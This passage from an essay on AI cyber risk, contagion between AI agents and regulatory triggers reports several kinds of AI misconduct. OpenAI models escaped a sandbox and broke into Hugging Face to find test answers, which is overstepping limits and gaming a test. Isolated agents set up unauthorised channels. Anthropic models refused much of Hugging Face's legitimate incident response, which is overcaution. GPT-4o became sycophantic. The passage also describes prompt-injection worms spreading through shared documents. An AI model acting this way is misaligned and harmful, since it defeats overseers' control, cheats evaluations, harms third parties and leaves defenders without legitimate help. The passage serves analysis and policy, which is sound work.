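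Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier range and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models got these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
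|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The models tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

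The test shows that good security settings alone may no longer keep out a model with these abilities. It shows less about a company's chances against a real attack, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them more initial access than intended, and no active defenders were looking for them. AISI gave a similar warning when it tested Mythos Preview in April, noting that its ranges lacked defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

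The attacks took hours, which could give defenders time to stop many of them. Suppose a security team has a 20% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour and can always remove one it notices. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice only about 3% of the time (0.8^15.4), but one lasting 5.3 hours would escape about 31% of the time. A faster model would therefore get past the same team more often, even if it were no better at hiding. Failed attempts are also cheap. At $168 per attempt and a success rate of about 3%, an attacker would spend about $5,000 on the model for each successful break-in, provided the defenders did not learn from earlier attempts.

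Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model had improved more at breaking in than at hiding. Its average success rate on vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score on evading detection was 52%, up from 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, because a target can be hardened further than Zero Energy, which follows many recommended practices.

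The layout of a network can also limit an attack. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of a network in which each machine could connect only to what it needed. The AI attacker took full control of one deliberately exposed computer and extracted login details from it, but its repeated attempts to go further failed. The account comes from Zero Networks, which sells this kind of protection, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even so, the result suggests that a simple restriction on connections can stop an attacker that has already overcome several other defences.

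### Attacks on real organisations

Officials saw no great surge in attacks for months after Mythos Preview appeared. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that AI was helping software makers find and fix far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC still expected many more incidents in the coming months.

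Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

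In the harm formula, this is mainly an increase in attempts. It partly supports the infrastructure view, because organisations that had fixed the familiar weaknesses would have avoided these attacks. But more attempts may also defeat defences that used to be good enough. If a hospital has one neglected computer that a human attacker would find in one year out of ten, and AI allows attackers to search ten times as often, the hospital can expect about one break-in a year, even though the computer and the method of attack are the same.

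### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had tried to give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

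Anthropic based this release decision on both the model's capability and the state of the world's defences. It restricted the model because of how skilled it was, and chose partners whose software many other people depend on so that they could fix that software before attackers had similar tools. In effect, Anthropic was trying to create what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. If most important software had already been free of serious flaws, the same model would have posed less risk and Anthropic would have had less reason to restrict it.

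The programme favours organisations that already have strong security teams. A small hospital did not get the model, although it benefits if Microsoft or Apple repairs a program it uses. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements. Each new partner can search more software but is also another place where someone could steal access to the model.

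### How fast people fixed the flaws

In the project's first weeks, its partners found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that progress on software security used to be limited by finding flaws, but was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

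According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, by the same date, 45 days after the project launched, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. The maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97 of them, or about 6%. At that average rate of about two a day, fixing the other 1,499 would have taken nearly two more years.

That projection is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic had reported some of the flaws only recently, the count includes only confirmed fixes, and maintainers can also use AI. By the autumn, large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in October alone. But a fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and the test of GLM 5.3 on Firefox showed that a published fix can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. A hospital that installs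 updates every three months may therefore be at greater risk than before, even though software makers are working faster.

Installing updates quickly can also cause harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike intended the update to help its software recognise new attacks, and had released it to everyone at once. The company then promised to send such updates to a small group of customers first, which catches more errors but delays protection for everyone else.

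The risk adds up even if each patch is very safe. If every patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 300 a month has about a 26% chance of at least one breakdown that month (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). At 1,000 patches, the chance is about 63%. The organisation can test each patch first, but then the flaws stay open for longer. Patching is therefore a barrier with limited capacity, and an increase in flaws can exceed that capacity even if the staff are skilled.

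In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computer, but a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on the machines its wards depend on.

It is hard to tell how much Glasswing helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Exploitation did not surge until at least the autumn, which could mean that the buffer worked or that criminals were slow to adopt new tools. The patching figures show that a buffer of a few weeks would have been far too short, since most of the reported flaws had no confirmed fix by then.

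### The break-in at Hugging Face

Withholding a model from the public does not help if it can escape while its developer is testing it. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported in July 2026 that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broken into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill by finding the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent.

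The two models harmed another company even though neither the public nor criminals were using them. An assessor who counted only customers would have rated the models' reach as zero.

Besides capability, the harm required a way out of the test environment, a connection to the internet and a weakness in Hugging Face's defences. A less skilled model might have failed to escape the same environment, but even these models could not have reached Hugging Face from a computer with no physical connection to any network.

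OpenAI's capability thresholds left a gap. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and it had not yet given any model that rating. OpenAI later said that Astra, the first model to receive it, was not involved in the incident. A threshold based on access might have worked better, for example by requiring strong containment for any test that encourages a model to hack.

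Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In these incidents and OpenAI's, the models mostly got in by basic methods such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin. Most of the incidents were therefore more likely due to weak containment than to a sudden leap in hacking ability. Developers could prevent many such incidents by cutting tests off from the internet and removing working passwords.

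Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's defenders first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from Z.ai. Someone investigating a break-in asks many of the same questions as someone planning one, so Anthropic's safeguards hampered the victim of an attack by another company's AI. Developers could reduce this problem by vetting security teams in advance, but a small organisation may not think to apply until it is under attack.

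## How connections between systems spread harm

A hospital that has fixed every flaw in its own computers may still have to turn patients away if its laboratory, electricity company or security software maker fails. A fault can spread through connections between systems even if nobody is attacking and the fault can do nothing except spread.

### When a fault keeps spreading

A forwarded WhatsApp rumour dies out if each recipient passes it on to fewer than one other person on average. Epidemiologists call this average the *reproduction number*: the number of new cases that one case causes when everyone else is still healthy. The simplest version is:

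reproduction number = contacts × chance of passing the fault on to each contact

Suppose a corrupted file has a 5% chance of passing from one computer to each computer it exchanges files with. If every computer has 10 such contacts, the reproduction number (the average number of computers each affected computer passes the file to) is 0.5. The first case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, then an eighth, so about two computers are affected in all, including the first. With 30 contacts and the same 5% chance, the reproduction number is 1.5, and the file may keep spreading until too few unaffected computers remain to sustain it.

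Doubling the audience doubled the harm in the forger's case, but harm from contagion can rise much faster than the number of contacts. If each infected computer has 19 contacts, the reproduction number is 0.95 and the average outbreak affects 20 computers. With 21 contacts, the reproduction number is 1.05 and the outbreak could reach much of the network. An assessor who had seen only small outbreaks might not expect two more contacts to make such a difference.

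Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, call outbreaks with a reproduction number below one "stuttering chains". They estimate that the number was about 0.3 for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* explains that runaway spread is possible but not certain when the number is above one. In the network with 30 contacts, about 40% of outbreaks would still die out by chance, mostly in the first few steps.

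The average also doesn't show how unevenly a fault spreads. If one computer in ten sent files to 300 others and the rest sent none, the average would still be 30 contacts, but nine out of ten faults that started on a random computer would spread no further. The tenth fault would reach about 15 computers at once.

### Why a few hubs matter so much

Kephart and White, who worked on computer viruses at IBM, applied this reasoning to networks in 1991. They used a *spreading rate*, which is how fast an infected computer infects each neighbour, divided by how fast people repair infected computers. If all computers have similar numbers of links, a virus persists when:

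spreading rate > 1 ÷ average number of links

In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that this can be badly wrong for networks with hubs, which have far more links than the average computer. A hub with 100 times as many links is about 100 times as likely to catch a virus early on, and can then pass it to 100 times as many others. Its contribution therefore grows with the square of its links, and the condition becomes:

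spreading rate > average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

Two hypothetical networks each have 100,000 computers, with an average of 10 links per computer. In the first, every computer has exactly 10 links, so the threshold is 0.1. In the second, 1% of the computers are hubs with 505 links and the rest have five. The average of the squared link counts is 2,575, so the threshold is about 0.004, roughly 26 times lower. A virus with a spreading rate of 0.05 would die out in the first network and persist in the second.

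The formula assumes that repaired computers can catch the virus again, that every link is equally infectious, and that computers link at random, though some have more links than others. In the networks Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the average of the squared numbers of links increases without limit as the network grows, so the threshold falls to zero and even a barely infectious virus can persist. Because real networks are finite, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, calls a threshold of exactly zero unrealistic, but warns that a calculation that ignores hubs can still overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

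Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues object in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008) that the formula would treat two networks with the same numbers of links as identical, even if the links were arranged very differently. They instead calculate the threshold from the full map of connections, as one divided by the map's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. This is more accurate, but it requires a map that nobody has for the AI agents now in use.

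Records of real viruses fit both theories in part. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. But Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed 814 viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000 and found that some types typically survived for 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Their model predicts that the low threshold on such a network makes even a weak virus hard to eradicate, but that the virus will infect very few computers at any time, which matches the records.

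Hubs also make defence easier. If the second network's owners protected the 1,000 hubs, the remaining computers would have at most five links each, and the threshold would rise to at least 0.2. Protecting 1,000 computers chosen at random would have almost no effect.

### A worm and a faulty update

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. A common estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of those online, though this was little more than a guess. Morris did not design it to destroy data. It did most of its damage by repeatedly reinfecting the same machines until they were too busy running copies of it to do anything else.

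The worm was contagious in the strict sense, because each infected computer tried to infect others. Connections that spread a fault often carry the repair as well. Some administrators disconnected their machines, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from colleagues who were sending instructions for removing it.

In the CrowdStrike outage, every machine received the faulty update directly from CrowdStrike. People sometimes describe the outage as if it had spread from one computer to the next, but none of the machines passed it on, so the reproduction number was zero. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that were off during that time were safe even if every machine around them crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included many essential services.

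When many systems fail together because they share a component, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. An assessor would need to know how many systems use the component, how important those systems are, and how quickly its supplier can withdraw a bad version, because counting the links between the systems would not reveal the danger.

Common-mode failures can be much worse than separate ones even when average downtime is the same. If 100 hospitals each use a different records system, and each system fails on 1% of days, then on an average day one hospital is in trouble and can send its patients elsewhere. The chance that ten are in trouble on the same day is negligible. If all 100 use one system that also fails on 1% of days, the average is still one hospital a day, but on three or four days a year all the hospitals lose their records system at once and there is nowhere to send the patients.

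The two kinds of failure can also combine. The Morris worm ran on only two families of computer, so its spread depended on a shared weakness as well as a network. Greater variety among computers would have protected the internet from both the worm and a faulty update, but cutting the links between them would not have protected it from the update.

### Tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He thought two features made some systems especially dangerous. The first is *complex interaction*, in which parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, in which each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack or chance to improvise. A university is complex but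 loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, however careful the staff are.

Perrow also argued that safety devices can make a system more dangerous by adding more parts that interact. CrowdStrike's software is an example, since its customers had installed it to protect their computers.

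Financial trading shows how much speed matters. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in 45 minutes. Staff saw that something was wrong but did not find the cause in time. If each order had needed a person's approval, the same fault would have cost far less.

Todd La Porte and colleagues challenged Perrow's theory with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where mistakes could easily be disastrous. They found that constant training, open reporting of errors and overlapping checks kept accidents very rare. Perrow had classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become much safer since 1984. Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that the theory explains few real accidents. Perrow accepted that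 many famous disasters, including Chernobyl, came from more ordinary failures of equipment and management.

These objections show that "inevitable" is too strong, but they don't refute the weaker claim that speed and hidden interactions make faults harder to contain. Aviation also had decades of accident investigations to learn from, while companies are connecting AI agents over a much shorter period and with few such investigations.

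*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in essential services, describes a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. The change strains neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same bad information, which slows recovery. None of these steps requires an exceptionally able model. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what such an assistant can do, what it connects to and how far its mistakes can spread, and keeping a way to undo its actions.

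### Harmful instructions that pass between AI agents

An AI agent reads messages and documents and writes new ones, which other agents may read. If a message contains an instruction to do something harmful and pass the message on, and agents obey it, the instruction can spread like a computer worm.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in 36 simulated workplaces and households with three to 12 people each. Every person had an AI assistant with its own private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but their users exchanged ordinary documents. The researchers planted one poisoned document in each simulation and recorded how far its instruction travelled:

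| Model | Assistants that took up the instruction | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in turn | Chance of taking it up after reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, the instruction reached 60–80% of assistants running Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS or DeepSeek. Assistants infected early passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The spread was very uneven, as in networks with hubs. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it, so wiping the assistants' memories would not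 have ended the outbreak.

These figures are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against a well-run company. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, every assistant in a simulation used the same model, and the software running the assistants did not screen their memories. The main attack also required the assistants to be able to send files to an outside service, which a company can block. In one test, a simple filter caught every infected memory but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones.

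*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that the threat of harmful messages spreading between AI agents was "real but currently limited". In the experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had saved in files. Agents that had saved the harmful message among their core instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so each would need to meet about two others for the message to keep spreading (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8). Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need to meet about six.

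A brief warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Agents busy with a task were less likely to pass the message on, often because they forgot. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated social network, their usual methods no longer produced a message that kept spreading. They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages, none very successful.

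*AgentWorm* (2026) reported a much higher modelled reproduction number, 21 to 32 for agents with five contacts each. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that people clean up only 5% of infected agents in each round of contact, which gives a typical agent about 20 rounds in which to infect others. If people cleaned up half of them each round, the same formula would give roughly 1.6 to 2.4, which is still above one. How quickly people notice and repair infected agents therefore matters as much as how easily the agents are fooled.

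The number of readers can matter just as much. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that a tenfold drop in the chance of transmission is cancelled out if each message reaches ten times as many agents. In one simulated stock market, where every agent reads every post on a shared forum, even the most resistant model the paper considers would pass the threshold once there were more than ten agents. The paper also warns that agents can spread harm without being hijacked. If one compromised agent posts a false rumour and the others trade on it in good faith, defences that look for hijacked agents will find only the one that posted it.

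Agents also pass on accidental errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a December 2025 study by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared ways of organising teams of agents. Relative to a single agent, errors grew about 17-fold when the agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, but only about fourfold when a central agent coordinated them. Because the central agent is a hub, this arrangement reduces accidental errors but makes a failure of that one agent much more serious.

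Testing each group of agents separately can miss the danger of compromise spreading between groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Each compromised agent in a well-connected group compromises 0.75 others in that group, and each one in a more isolated group compromises 0.45 others there. Either group would pass a test that required this number to be below one, because an outbreak confined to that group would die out. But each compromised well-connected agent also compromises 0.40 isolated ones, and each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 well-connected ones. If 100 well-connected agents are compromised at the start, the next three rounds of spread produce 115, about 126 and about 138 new cases. The combined reproduction number is 1.09, so the outbreak keeps growing.

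There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained hidden instructions for AI readers. It also cites OpenAI's report that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models to resist attacks, with no effect outside the simulated tools. Neither case is an outbreak that harmed anyone, but they suggest that the ingredients for one now also exist outside researchers' experiments.

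### Many services that depend on one model

When thousands of companies build their products on the same model, a fault in that model is a common-mode failure, meaning that it can disrupt many of those products at once. Jones (2026) reports in *Claude Outage Disrupts AI Services, Raises Crypto Concerns* that an outage at Anthropic on 29 September 2026 disrupted its chatbot, its coding and office tools, and the API that other companies' products use to reach its models. A company that used Claude both to write its software and to answer its customers would have lost both services at the same time.

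A second supplier helps if the two fail independently. In that case, if each is unavailable 1% of the time, both will be down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. But rival services can fail from the same cause. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that all three services also had trouble on 3 September, though their providers had identified no common cause.

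A model can also fail while appearing to work. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and sometimes encouraged users' delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Like the CrowdStrike update, it came from one source and reached a huge number of people, but bad advice is much harder to notice than a crashed computer.

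Switching to a different model protects against such errors only if that model makes different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in 2025 by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model may therefore become less useful for catching the errors that remain.

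The remedies for contagion and common-mode failure can conflict. If a company gave all its agents the one model that best resists harmful instructions, it would reduce the chance of contagion, but an outage of that model would stop every agent. Using four different models would limit the damage from any one outage, but might leave some agents easy to infect.

### Whether capability and connection can be scored separately

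The CrowdStrike outage did enormous harm through connections between systems, and AI capability played no part. An AI agent's abilities, however, can affect how easily it passes on a fault and how many contacts it has. If they do, an assessor cannot score a model's capability and its surroundings separately and treat the two as unrelated.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at stopping attacks from spreading between agents. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to resist a malicious message mainly because it was too weak to carry it, failing to write anything to its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, recognised the message as a worm, deleted it and warned the next agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that capability alone predicts resistance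 poorly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to develop an attack that spread reliably among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. They expect stronger models to make such attacks more expensive but not impossible.

More capable agents are also likely to have more contacts, because people find more uses for them. Suppose each of a company's agents has eight contacts and a 10% chance of passing a harmful instruction to each one, for a reproduction number of 0.8. The company then switches to better agents, which have only a 5% chance, but staff connect each one to 30 others and the reproduction number rises to 1.5. An outbreak could now sustain itself, which was not possible before, but a test of the model alone would show only that the chance of transmission had halved.

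Agents can also make connections that nobody gave them. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who relied on the network diagram would have counted no contacts between them. Whether agents can create such connections depends on their capability, and whether they do so when told to stay isolated also depends on their training.

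The objection to separate scores is therefore largely right, but the two factors can still be measured separately. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* recommends something similar for diseases, where the reproduction number also combines contacts with transmission. A company could test how often its agents pass on a planted instruction under realistic conditions, count how many other agents each one actually reaches, and repeat both measurements whenever it changes the model or its access. It should not set separate pass marks for the model and the network, because the combination can fail even if both pass.

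The number of contacts is often easier to control than the chance of transmission. A company may not know whether that chance is 5% or 6%, and a new attack could change it overnight. If the company limits each agent to 15 contacts, the reproduction number is 0.75 or 0.9, and it stays below one as long as the chance of transmission is under about 6.7%. However, agents with fewer contacts are less useful, and warnings take longer to reach them. The limit also doesn't protect against a fault in the model that all the agents share.

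## What should trigger legal duties and safeguards

A company can choose to limit its agents' contacts, but a law that requires such precautions needs a trigger, a rule that sets which companies and models have duties and when those duties begin. Danger is hard to measure, so lawmakers have mostly used numbers that are supposed to rise with it, such as computing power, revenue or number of users.

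### The triggers now in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplications). The strictest rules, including the duty to publish a frontier safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the cost, but a new company with billions in investment and few sales could also avoid those rules while training an extremely dangerous model.

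Other American lawmakers have copied California. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that New York's RAISE Act originally also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. In March 2026, New York dropped that provision and adopted California's wording. This left a gap in the law's coverage, because distilled models can have much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. Illinois and a draft federal bill also use California's threshold.

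The EU's AI Act uses compute, capability and reach to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest rules. These rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models and significant for the EU market because of their reach or harmful effects. A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable.

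The European Commission can also designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to these. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. It is unclear whether reach alone could justify designating a less capable model. The phrase "or an impact" suggests that it could, but the definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities.

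The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bases extra duties on the number of users rather than on capability. The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients of the service in the Union", about a tenth of the EU's population.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. But the trigger is useful only if the most capable models exceed the threshold.

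In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training. A reply to the post suggests that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded it. If so, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer in California, but duties tied to individual frontier models would not apply to most of its releases.

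The same threshold may soon cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be far behind the frontier by then.

Both errors arise because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency triples every year:

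compute needed for a given ability after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. Cutting a threshold to a tenth therefore keeps it useful for only about two more years. The decline in required computation would also weaken international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster could eventually do the same work.

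Anthropic nevertheless wants the lower figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expected this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. The proposal is more credible because it goes against the company's immediate interest. However, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's training is more efficient, because the leading developers usually keep their compute figures secret.

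Despite Anthropic's disclosure, compute still has some use as a measure, because a company's larger training runs at any one time will tend to produce its stronger models. But regulators would have to update the threshold often, and a model below it could still be dangerous. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, but a poor reason to impose expensive safeguards or to exempt a model from all scrutiny. SB 53 mostly imposes light duties. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policies.

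The Center for Data Innovation would replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on relevant capabilities, updated so that it keeps covering a relatively small number of models. That would avoid regulating hundreds of ordinary models, but a model does not become safer when a better one appears. If a model can break into most hospitals' computer systems today and hospitals do not improve their defences, it will be just as dangerous in two years, when 50 others may be more capable. The trigger would need a fixed level of dangerous capability as well as a comparison with the most capable models.

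### Counting ChatGPT's users

The DSA now applies to one AI service, ChatGPT, which the European Commission classified as a "very large online search engine" in its press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections, public security, minors and users' mental health, among other things. It must also commission independent audits and give outside researchers access to data.

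OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, because many conversations involve no web search. The designation may not cover those conversations, although Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission has not settled this. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT "that retrieves, not the part that talks". On that reading, the duties would not cover much of the persuasive ability that researchers have measured in chatbots.

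The process was also slow compared with ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI reported about 41 million EU search users for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and about 120 million for the six months to September. The Commission designated the service eleven months after the second period ended, and the extra duties will start about four months later.

Companies can also dispute who counts as a user. The clothing retailer Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users in the EU but argued that only about 30 million should count, because it sold many of the products itself and the DSA's rules concern products from other sellers. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected this argument because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own products. An AI company could make a similar argument about people who use its chatbot inside another company's app.

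A designation also does not ensure that the safeguards work. X had been subject to the DSA's strictest rules since 2023, but they did not prevent the flood of sexualised images generated by Grok.

### Harm before release

It is disputed whether the AI Act applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible and released the other model involved only after the incident had begun. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market, as MLex (2026) explains, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had set up a test in a closed environment, but the models acted on real computers. The Act describes real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, so an accidental escape fits neither category well.

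The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pretraining run. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that there is no consensus on how its powers apply to models still in testing. Since August, regulators have been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those powers are of little use when no customer has the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators might need to restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

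Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in may have depended on when it released one of the models involved. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the lawyers Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch note that agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the internal model. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. They argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, it could have done the same damage without clearly triggering a duty to report it.

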